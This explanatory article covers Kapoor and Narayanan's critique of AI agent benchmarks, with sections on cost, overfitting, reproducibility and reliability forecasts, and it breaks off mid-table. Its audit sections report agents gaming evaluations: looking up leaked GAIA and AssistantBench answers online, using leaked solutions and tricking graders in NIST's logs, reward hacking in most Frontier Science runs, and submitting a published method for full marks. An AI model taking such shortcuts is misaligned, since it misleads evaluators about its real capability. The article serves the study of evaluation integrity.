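# Kapoor and Narayanan's "AI Agents That Matter" and their forecasts about agent reliability

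## What the 2024 paper showed about agents and cost

In July 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published *AI Agents That Matter*, a critique of how their field tests AI agents. They argued that the usual tests rewarded systems that were needlessly expensive, that fitted the test too closely, or whose results others could not reproduce. In *New paper*, a post in their newsletter Normal Tech, Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that agents could already do many of the things people want from an assistant, but not reliably enough to succeed as products.

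A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can explain how to book a flight but cannot book one. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes actions, such as running code or using a website, to complete a task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly.

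The word "agent" is loosely defined. Under an older definition in AI, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it is an agent, including a thermostat. Kapoor and colleagues used existing definitions, rather than adding their own, to list the features that make people call a system more "agentic": a complex environment and goals that come without instructions for reaching them; little supervision by the user; and a design in which the model uses tools, plans, or decides what happens next. On this view, ChatGPT with a plugin that reads email is more agentic than ChatGPT alone, and more agentic still if it can send email without asking for confirmation. Because the boundary is loose, a short loop that calls a model again after a failed test also counts as an agent.

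Agent products were doing badly at the time. The handheld Rabbit R1 and the wearable Humane AI Pin were marketed as ways to reduce or end people's dependence on their phones, but Normal Tech judged both too slow and unreliable. Devin, an "AI software engineer" that Cognition had announced four months earlier to great excitement, had received a scathing video review and was still available only through a waitlist. More modest tools, such as ChatGPT's mode for running code and analysing data, had proved useful. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it was too early to say whether agents were all hype, but they thought lax evaluation was feeding the hype.

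### The HumanEval experiment

The paper's best-known result concerns HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Most of the problem descriptions include a few example tests, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a separate set of tests. An agent can write a program, run it on the example tests, and try again if it fails.

Kapoor and colleagues took three published agents whose code was public. LDB runs the program and uses a model to debug it. LATS explores alternative paths through the process of writing the code. Reflexion has the model set down why its last attempt was wrong before it writes another. Against these they set three baselines of their own:

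- Retry calls the same model again, up to five times in all, until a solution passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that governs how random the model's output is, from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model (Llama-3 8B) and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

Retry succeeds on some second attempts even at temperature zero, where a model should repeat itself, because in practice the output still varies a little from call to call.

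The team ran every agent five times on all 164 problems, at the prices of April 2024. The main results, with GPT-4 as the model everywhere except in escalation, were these:

| Agent | Mean accuracy | Mean cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
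| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming and LDB were effectively tied in accuracy, since the gap of a tenth of a point is far smaller than the spread between runs of either one. Reflexion cost about 60% more than warming, LDB two and a half times as much, and LATS some 55 times as much. Reflexion and LATS were also, on average, slightly less accurate than a single call to GPT-4 with no scaffold. The paper's statement that LDB costs over 50% more than warming holds for the version with GPT-4 in both roles, but not for the version in which GPT-4 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-3.5 debugged it. That version reached 91.0% accuracy for $2.19.

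HumanEval may have been in the training data of the April 2024 models, so the team repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results were similar, with warming scoring 90.6% at a cost of $3.88 and LATS scoring 83.5% at a cost of $360.

HumanEval suits retrying unusually well because the agent can use the example tests to decide when to stop. Scores were also already close to the maximum, and moving from a single call to warming solved only about six more problems. Debugging or reflection may still help elsewhere, but the result shows that nobody had good grounds for crediting them with the gains on this benchmark, because the developers of the elaborate agents had not compared them with anything as simple as warming.

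### The Pareto frontier and joint optimisation

If accuracy alone is a bad guide, the natural alternative is to plot it against cost. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. Plain GPT-4, with 89.6% accuracy for $1.93, seems to be on the frontier, since no single agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate.

But a developer can also mix agents. Suppose a program sends each problem to warming with probability 0.75 and to escalation with probability 0.25. The expected cost of a full run is 0.75 × $2.45 + 0.25 × $0.27, or about $1.91, and the expected accuracy is 0.75 × 93.2 + 0.25 × 85.0, or just over 91%. The mixture is cheaper and more accurate than plain GPT-4, so plain GPT-4 drops off the frontier. A developer can reach any point on the straight line between two agents this way, so Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a convex curve.

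Developers who measure an agent's cost can also try to lower it. The paper demonstrates this with HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and DSPy, a framework that improves an agent's prompts automatically. DSPy does this largely by adding worked examples to the prompt, up to eight by default. The examples raise accuracy, but the developer pays for their text on every call. The Princeton team changed the search to look for both high accuracy and short examples, varying the number and choice of examples, the temperature, and whether to include formatting instructions.

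With GPT-3.5, the variable cost (the cost of each additional question) was 53% lower than with DSPy's defaults, at similar accuracy. With Llama-3-70B, it was 41% lower, and accuracy fell from about 62% to 60%. Accuracy here is the share of questions for which the agent retrieved every document it needed, which is easier to check than whether its answer was correct. The test set had only 200 questions.

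The search costs money up front, so the method saves money only after enough use. For GPT-3.5, the search cost $2.71, compared with $0.03 for DSPy's cheapest optimiser, but each question then cost 0.174 cents instead of 0.384 cents. The savings cover the extra search cost after a little under 1,300 questions; the paper gives a rounded figure of 1,350 for both models. Compared with DSPy's other optimiser, which runs a similar search, the new method saves money almost at once. These sums are tiny, and "AI Agents That Matter" presents the method only as a starting point, but the same calculation applies to an agent that handles millions of requests.

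### Evaluating a model and choosing a product

"AI Agents That Matter" distinguishes model evaluation from downstream evaluation. In model evaluation, researchers want to know whether a new architecture or training method works. Dollar cost is an awkward measure for this because prices change, and a large provider may charge less than a small one for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model, so it is sensible to hold computing power constant instead. In downstream evaluation, a company is choosing a system for its product and needs to know what it would cost at current prices.

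Measures used in place of dollar cost can mislead. To promote its model Mixtral 8x22B, the French developer Mistral published a chart that used "active parameters", the part of the network that works on any given word, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, looked about as expensive as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one hosting service charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B. The paper recommends publishing the counts of input and output tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

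NovelQA shows how a benchmark that serves researchers well can mislead buyers. It tests whether models can handle very long texts by giving them a whole novel followed by all the questions about it. "AI Agents That Matter" compared this approach with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model sees only ten short passages selected by a search step. Accuracy was practically identical, at 67.8% and 67.9%, though the team could afford only one run of each. Retrieval cost about half as much on the benchmark ($52.80 against $99.80). Real readers, however, tend to ask one question at a time. For a single question about a new novel, the long-text method cost $1.12, about 22 times as much as retrieval (about 5 cents). A developer who relied on the benchmark would have underestimated retrieval's cost advantage tenfold.

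### Whether retrying is meaningless

The paper's section on cost ends with a strong claim, that accuracy "can be improved by scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying". This is clearly right in the sense that retrying can raise a score without any new idea. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker picks out correct answers, then *k* attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 30% chance on one attempt therefore has an 83% chance over five.

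Still, "meaningless" is too strong, because how fast accuracy climbs with spending is a fact about a system. "AI Agents That Matter" cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which went from near 0% with one attempt to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. The paper also leaves open that planning and reflection might help on tasks harder than HumanEval. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and computation at answering time has become one of the main sources of progress.

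ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. This scored 43% on the first version of the test and cost $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Six months later Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% for $2,900 by evolving candidate programs, keeping and recombining the better ones. Mass sampling produced a real advance, but a table of accuracy alone would have left out most of Berman's improvement, which was cutting the cost to about a fourteenth of Greenblatt's.

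The same Princeton group later tested agents on harder tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at a total cost of about $40,000. On six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. On three benchmarks, the team also had a language model read the records of the runs. Agents that explicitly checked their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, and those that recovered from an error mid-run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. These are correlations, and easier tasks may leave more room for recovery, but they suggest that checking and debugging do help on harder problems.

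Raising a model's reasoning setting was a less dependable way to improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. This finding deserves some caution because "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models. Ndzomga (2026) also points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that the group ran each combination of model and scaffold just once, so small differences may be noise.

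### How far cost reporting has spread

The group first posted its HumanEval results about two months before the paper. By July 2024, Normal Tech was already reporting that accuracy-cost curves were becoming common in agent research, but in the leaderboard paper of October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues still complained that evaluations rarely reported what agents cost.

Their own leaderboard, HAL, was an attempt to fix this. Its software runs many agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, under the same conditions, and automatically records token use and cost in dollars. The most expensive model reached the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost on only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, among the cheapest, reached it on seven. Buyers therefore often paid more without getting better accuracy, although Flash was not necessarily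 the best agent, since a cheap system with modest accuracy can also be on the frontier. The scaffold mattered too. On one web benchmark, two combinations of scaffold and model differed by only two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

Some of the scores for SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, on *HAL*, from Princeton's SAgE team, resemble the HumanEval result. In a scaffold with tools, o3 solved 9.2% of the problems for $111, while the smaller o4-mini, with no tools and low reasoning effort, solved the same share for $1.74.

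By late 2026 cost per task had become a standard column on several leading leaderboards. The testing company Artificial Analysis put both OpenAI's ranking by score and its hold on most of the cost-per-task Pareto frontier in the headline of *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It found that the new GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of two months before, at about 15% of the cost per task. ARC Prize, which organises ARC-AGI, also reports cost alongside score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score of that year's contest as 24% at $0.20 per task, and the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots every system's score against its cost.

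Arena, a company that ranks models by how they perform for its users, comes a step closer to downstream evaluation by measuring costs on tasks that people bring to its site. Its leaderboard of 13 August 2026 listed nine models on the frontier, from Claude Opus 5 at $1.78 for a median task to GPT 5.6 Luna at 4 cents (Arena, 2026). Running Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort raised the cost to $3.31 and slightly lowered the score.

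These figures are hard to compare across leaderboards. Arena counts at most the first three tasks of a session, because long sessions accumulate text that makes each later task more expensive. For ranking coding agents, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* applies providers' list prices and adjusts for how often a model can reuse text it has already processed. That adjustment can be large, since reused input costs a twentieth of the normal rate with GPT-6.2 Astra. The NovelQA cost gap would therefore be much narrower today for someone who asks several questions about the same book in quick succession. Many programmers pay a flat subscription and never see a price per task.

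The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of agents that work through a command line, lacked detailed cost records like HAL's when Ndzomga collected data from it. Measuring cost is also expensive, because a single run of one agent on HAL's 50-task software engineering benchmark cost a median of $163 and as much as $1,600. Princeton's SAgE team has since stopped adding new models to HAL and turned to measuring reliability.

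## Overfitting and irreproducible results in agent benchmarks

Reporting cost alongside accuracy helps only if the accuracy figure predicts how well an agent will do on tasks outside the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that it often did not, because developers could fit their agents to the test and different teams ran and graded the same benchmark in different ways.

### Holdouts and levels of generality

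Agent benchmarks are small, typically a few hundred tasks. In principle, a developer could score 100% with an agent that only looks up each task's answer in a table. Anyone reading the code would spot a lookup table, but subtler kinds of overfitting are hard to detect. Kapoor and colleagues considered such overfitting a much more serious problem than contamination, in which a model is merely exposed to test questions during training, because a developer can program knowledge of the questions directly into an agent.

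The usual protection in machine learning is a holdout set, test material that developers never see. What it should contain depends on how general the agent is supposed to be:

| Level of generality | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task, with examples that stay the same in kind | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
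| Task-specific | One task, such as booking a flight, even after the website changes | Examples of a different kind | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The last column comes from the team's survey of 17 benchmarks, of which only five passed. Even a stated intention to create the right holdout was enough to pass. Seven benchmarks had no holdout and, by the team's count, no plan for one, although the MINT and τ-bench developers did intend to add new tasks.

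The survey also involved guesswork, because many developers had not said how general an agent they wanted to test. The standard for fully general benchmarks was demanding. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, had 300 hidden questions, but it did not meet this standard because nobody could tell whether they differed in kind from the public ones. Kapoor and colleagues doubted whether fully general benchmarks were necessary.

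They put the responsibility on the people who build benchmarks. Closing off shortcuts once is much easier than checking every agent for them.

### STeP on WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit and the programming site GitLab. In one task, the agent has to post a question in a forum about New York. In mid-2024, an agent called STeP led the leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than double that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten points ahead of the runner-up.

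STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. Several Reddit tasks, for example, involve opening a user's profile, which STeP did by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's web address. This stops working if the site changes the format of its addresses. An agent may need dozens of such steps in one task, so small risks add up. If each of 30 independent steps works 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 74% of the time.

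WebArena did not test for either weakness, since its websites never change and it has no held-out websites. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do drastically worse on new websites, where none of the fixed procedures would apply. This is very plausible, but they did not test it, so the size of the drop is unknown.

They also acknowledged that STeP's design suited its purpose. Its developers wanted reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, which a company automating work on a few familiar websites might also want. The score is misleading only if readers take it as an estimate of how well STeP handles the web in general.

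### Why the published scores did not reproduce

Kapoor and colleagues also checked whether the code and data released with a paper were enough to reproduce its results. They found five causes of trouble:

1. Scoring scripts assume a particular design of agent, so developers of other agents write their own.
2. Developers reuse benchmarks made for plain language models. Three HumanEval problems lack the example tests that agents use to check their work. The developers of Reflexion and LATS dropped those problems and LDB's developers wrote the missing tests, yet one leaderboard ranked LATS and LDB together.
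3. Agents are expensive to run, so few teams repeat their tests or publish error bars. At a cap of $4 per task, one full run of the coding agent SWE-Agent on SWE-bench, a set of over 2,000 real software problems, could cost more than $8,000.
4. Agents act in environments that react to them. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so posting tasks are much more likely to fail if they run one after another. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation.
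5. Without a standard procedure, bugs go unnoticed. The evaluations of LATS and STeP both marked some wrong results as correct. STeP's developers also left out eight tasks for unclear reasons, and LATS's developers left out one more besides the three without example tests.

In one of STeP's logs, the task was to ask a Pittsburgh forum where new drivers could practise. The site's rate limit blocked the post, and the agent correctly concluded that it could not continue, but the scoring software recorded a success.

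On HumanEval, LATS had a reported accuracy of 94.4% but scored 88.0% in the Princeton team's runs. About three points of the difference came from checking some solutions against only part of the tests. Reflexion had a reported accuracy of 91.0% and scored 87.8% in the team's runs.

The largest discrepancy was in the baseline score for plain GPT-4, which the LDB paper reported as 75.0% and the Princeton team measured as 89.6%. Adding LDB's debugger (running on GPT-3.5) to GPT-4 gained nearly 15 points in the reported figures but 1.4 in the rerun. Newer versions of GPT-4 may explain part of this, but even with the June 2023 models the gain was only 2.2 points. Kapoor and colleagues blamed many of these discrepancies more on the lack of standards than on mistakes by individual developers.

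Kapoor and colleagues also point out that benchmarks can understate how useful an agent is. Most test the agent alone, whereas real users correct it, answer its questions and approve important actions. The paper cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. However, tests that include a person are expensive, and their results depend on that person's skill.

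### CORE-Bench

The Princeton group later ran into several of these problems with its own benchmark. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can take the code and data from a published scientific paper, get the code to run, and answer questions about the results. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hardest version with the group's scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The group confirmed in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the score rose to 78%. The Claude Code run was also cheaper, at $87 compared with at least $153 on Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

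With Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but the older Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The group was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

Either explanation is awkward for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which was designed on the assumption that one scaffold could serve many models. Two months earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had reported in their leaderboard paper that CORE-Agent beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench. Comparing models on a single scaffold can favour those that happen to suit it. After the Claude Code result, the group urged AI companies to disclose their scaffold when they publish scores. It also pointed out that a company can train its models to suit its own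 scaffold, which puts outside developers at a disadvantage.

The rest of the improvement, from 78% to 95%, came from correcting the grading. When building the benchmark, the group had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to allow for normal variation between runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions were also ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The group checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct, and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online, which left two failures.

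Nobody noticed these faults when the best agents scored around 20%. They surfaced once an agent could solve a task correctly in a way the benchmark's builders had not expected. The corrected 95% is not comparable with the other scores on the leaderboard, because only this run's score was checked by hand.

On 3 December 2025 the group declared CORE-Bench solved. Reproducing papers in the real world may still be harder, because the benchmark includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and requires agents to reproduce only selected results. The group had set aside a private test set of different papers to use once an agent passed 80%, much as the 2024 critique recommended. It said it would now open this set for evaluation.

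### The GAIA answer leaks

The group also used GAIA for its later measurements of reliability. Each GAIA question has one short correct answer, and many require searching the web. In 2026 the group audited its scaffold and found three ways for an agent to get at the answers, which Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes:

- The input file for each task contained the correct answer. The software passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder that held the whole file.
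- The file paths of attachments included the name "GAIA", which effectively revealed to the agent that it was taking a well-known test.
- Copies of the questions and answers were online, and agents with web access sometimes went straight to them.

The group removed the answers from the files and the name from the paths, and blocked common sites that host copies. It had found many cases of agents using the online copies. It also reported that agents had access to the answers in the folder, but not whether any had used them. The audit also found faults that had lowered scores, such as a missing software component that made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

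While reading logs for their 2025 leaderboard paper, Kapoor and colleagues discovered eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in which agents had found the benchmark's answers online. They also learned that an agent supplied with τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. By then they had already paid for the runs and had to exclude the results.

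GAIA's maintainers have since closed the leaderboard for its validation questions, calling it "no longer informative", and accept results only for the hidden test set.

### Later audits

In the broadest early check, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, the grading did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task, and in seven, an agent could pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it. Kapoor was a co-author, so the check is not fully independent.

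On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, because some requests are deliberately impossible and doing nothing counted as the right response. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. WebArena's errors were smaller, overstating accuracy by 5.2%. Daniel Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes one of these errors, in which an agent gave the length of a journey as "45 + 8 minutes" and WebArena marked it correct, although the answer was 63 minutes.

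SWE-bench Verified, which replaced the flawed software engineering benchmark SWE-bench, is also flawed. It consists of 500 SWE-bench problems that experts screened for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the benchmark, and most of these flaws caused the tests to reject correct solutions. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

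OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini reproduced one solution when given only the task's ID. Contamination had become a reason to abandon a leading agent benchmark, which is evidence against the 2024 paper's claim that contamination mattered much less than overfitting by developers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then retracted the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top model must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were too lax or because it had seen the solutions. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable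 tasks at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Agents find these shortcuts themselves during the test, whereas a developer wrote STeP's in. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, searched its own logs and found agents using leaked solutions and gaming the grader. NIST also describes a test by the company Scale AI in which performance fell by about 15% when Hugging Face, a site that stores many benchmarks, was blocked.

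In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking (getting the score without doing the intended work) in 67% of the runs on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark. In another benchmark, an agent asked to discover an efficient sorting method submitted a published one and received full marks. Where the team could compare scores with and without a shortcut, they differed by 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 was full marks in the sorting task. These were selected comparisons, so they don't show how inflated benchmark scores are in general.

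An opportunity to cheat does not prove that a score is wrong. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) distinguished possible leaks from confirmed ones on the Princeton group's own leaderboard. They checked nine combinations of benchmark and scaffold for three ways answers could leak: training data, lookup during the test, and the test software. They could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 checks, partly because they treated missing records as "unknown". They confirmed leaks in four of the nine combinations, all through the test software or scaffold. They also noted that the leaderboard's repair records list 29 visits to online copies of GAIA.

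The same team tried to measure how much familiarity with SWE-bench Verified helps a model. They paired 100 of its problems with similar bug fixes from the same software projects and asked GPT-4.1 to name up to three files that needed changing. It succeeded on 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the others, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points. OpenAI's examples show that models have memorized some of the benchmark, but how much this raises their scores is uncertain.

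Some newer benchmarks include the protections that the critics asked for. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents one that follows Zhu and colleagues' checklist. It keeps the held-out test data from the agent, has a separate agent compute the score, and uses another to inspect each run for cheating. The developers also closed shortcuts that their pilot study had exposed. They say the main thing still missing is a comparison with human researchers.

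## Reliability as distinct from capability, and what the authors forecast

Even a well-built benchmark usually reports only an average score. An agent that scores 80% may solve the same 80% of tasks every time, or it may solve each task in four out of five attempts. A customer can learn to avoid a fixed set of hard tasks but can't plan around random failures. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore distinguish capability, which is what an agent can do at least some of the time, from reliability, which is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs.

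In *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter*, a talk to engineers, Kapoor (2025) linked capability to succeeding at least once in many attempts. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5), but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Kapoor's example was an assistant that orders food correctly 80% of the time, which is clearly capable of the job but would be a disaster as a product.

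### The compounding-error argument

In July 2024, Normal Tech used a flight-booking agent to explain part of that year's product failures. The argument has four premises:

1. Booking a flight takes dozens of calls to a language model.
2. Each call goes wrong with a probability of, say, 2%.
3. The errors are independent of one another.
4. Any single error ruins the booking.

The post stated the first three and assumed the fourth. The chance of success with *n* calls is then 0.98^*n*, which is about 62% for 24 calls, 48% for 36, and 30% for 60. Kapoor and Narayanan called such a system "completely useless", which is fair for an agent that spends a customer's money unattended. To complete 99% of bookings over 36 calls, the agent could make an error only about once in 3,600 calls.

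These figures depend heavily on errors being independent. If the same 2% of bookings go wrong at every step and the rest never do, the agent succeeds 98% of the time. If no booking has more than one error, 72% of bookings fail and the success rate drops to 28%. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, since some websites are harder to use than others, so 48% is likely too low for an agent with this error rate.

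Clustering also makes errors harder to fix. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transient errors, which a retry can correct, from persistent ones, which come from a systematic blind spot. A second model may also miss the persistent errors, because models often share training data and tend to fail in similar ways.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If an agent catches and repairs 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.2% per call, and success over 36 calls rises to about 93%, even though the individual calls are no better. This fits the post's suggestion that work on reliability could open up new uses for agents even if language models stopped improving. In his talk, Kapoor drew a parallel with ENIAC, an early computer whose thousands of vacuum tubes failed so often that it was out of action half the time until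 engineers concentrated on reliability.

Agents do recover from some problems. When Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults such as timeouts and failed logins with a probability of 20%, 12 of their 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. But a timeout usually produces an error message, while entering the wrong date in a booking form may not.

For errors of that kind, an agent needs a verifier, a separate check on its work. Narayanan discussed verifiers as a safeguard in an interview on TWIML AI's *AI Agents*, but Kapoor warned that retrying with a verifier can be less useful than it looks. Suppose a model is right on 30% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. If the agent retries until the verifier accepts an answer, that answer will be right 81% of the time, no matter how many attempts it takes. On a problem the model gets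 right only 1% of the time, the figure is 9%. The compounding argument is therefore most convincing for long tasks in which mistakes are hard to detect.

### The authors' statements, 2024 to 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in August 2024 with *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they argue that even transformative AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan debated this with Ajeya Cotra, who worries that dangerous effects could come faster and with less warning (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*).

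In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Nicholas Carlini and three co-authors of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. The table sorts what they said about agents, along with broader statements about AI that apply to agents.

| Source | The present | Conditions, possibilities and open questions | Forecasts |
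|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Tech, July 2024 | Agents "have a long way to go"; it is "too early to tell" whether they are all hype | Wide adoption depends on solving research problems, including reliability | Researchers will soon improve how they test agents |
| AI as Normal Technology, August 2024 | A system that is right 90% of the time is capable but not reliable | Can anyone build a deterministic system from components that behave randomly? | The techniques that reach 90% are "unlikely to get us to 100%"; organisations will take "a decade or more" to integrate AI |
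| Kapoor, 2025 | Agents already work in narrow roles | Claims that agents can replace whole professional workflows need much stronger evidence | Near-term value may come from agents inside larger products |
| AI as Normal Technology, April 2025 | | | The effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly |
| Cotra and Narayanan, 2025 | Narayanan has seen no sign that more computing power alone can solve reliability | A reliable shopping agent, even a slow and expensive one, would be "super convincing" | Effects outside AI companies will be gradual |
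| Asterisk, November 2025 | High benchmark scores do not show that a job is easy to automate | Agents may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Most existing benchmarks will saturate within a few years; agents will be useful where people can check their work |
| Normal Tech, February 2026 | Reliability lags behind capability | Unattended high-stakes use needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy | Agents are not on track to reach that level |

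Few of these forecasts have a date, and some of the dated remarks commit the authors to little. For example, the joint essay's best-known line is about the request "book me a flight to Paris". The essay compares AI with a human travel agent, who might pick an inconvenient flight but would not send the customer to London by accident. All six authors said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not handle this request reliably by the end of 2029, but an agent that booked flights perfectly in 2028 would not contradict them.

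According to a footnote, *AI 2027* predicted that developers would fix such flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Kapoor and Narayanan thought it would likely take much longer.

The essay also claims, more firmly, that AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods" until it matches top human experts at virtually everything. In May 2026, after Google said a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised the company's evidence but acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents could work alone, or nearly alone, on certain tasks for very long periods. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim unless those tasks are a narrow category.

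The forecast of slow economic effects is a poor test of the argument about reliability. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the slowness to several "speed limits", including the time companies need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Unreliable agents delay only the building of products, so adoption could remain slow even after agents became reliable.

In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said that he would change his mind if agents carried skills over from games and simulations to messy real-world work. He also said it would be strong evidence against his views if AI companies began letting their own systems make decisions across broad areas of the business. A participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reported that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also change Narayanan's mind.

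### The 2026 reliability study

By then the Princeton group had begun to measure reliability directly. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control judge whether a system is dependable, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They defined twelve metrics for these, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

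They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The team then reworded the instructions, introduced faults, and changed details of the environment such as date formats and tool names. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

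The table gives the lowest and highest scores in the final results on Princeton University's tracker, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on repeated attempts | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Choice of actions | Same mix of action types | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Same sequence of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
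| | Resources | Similar cost and effort each time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
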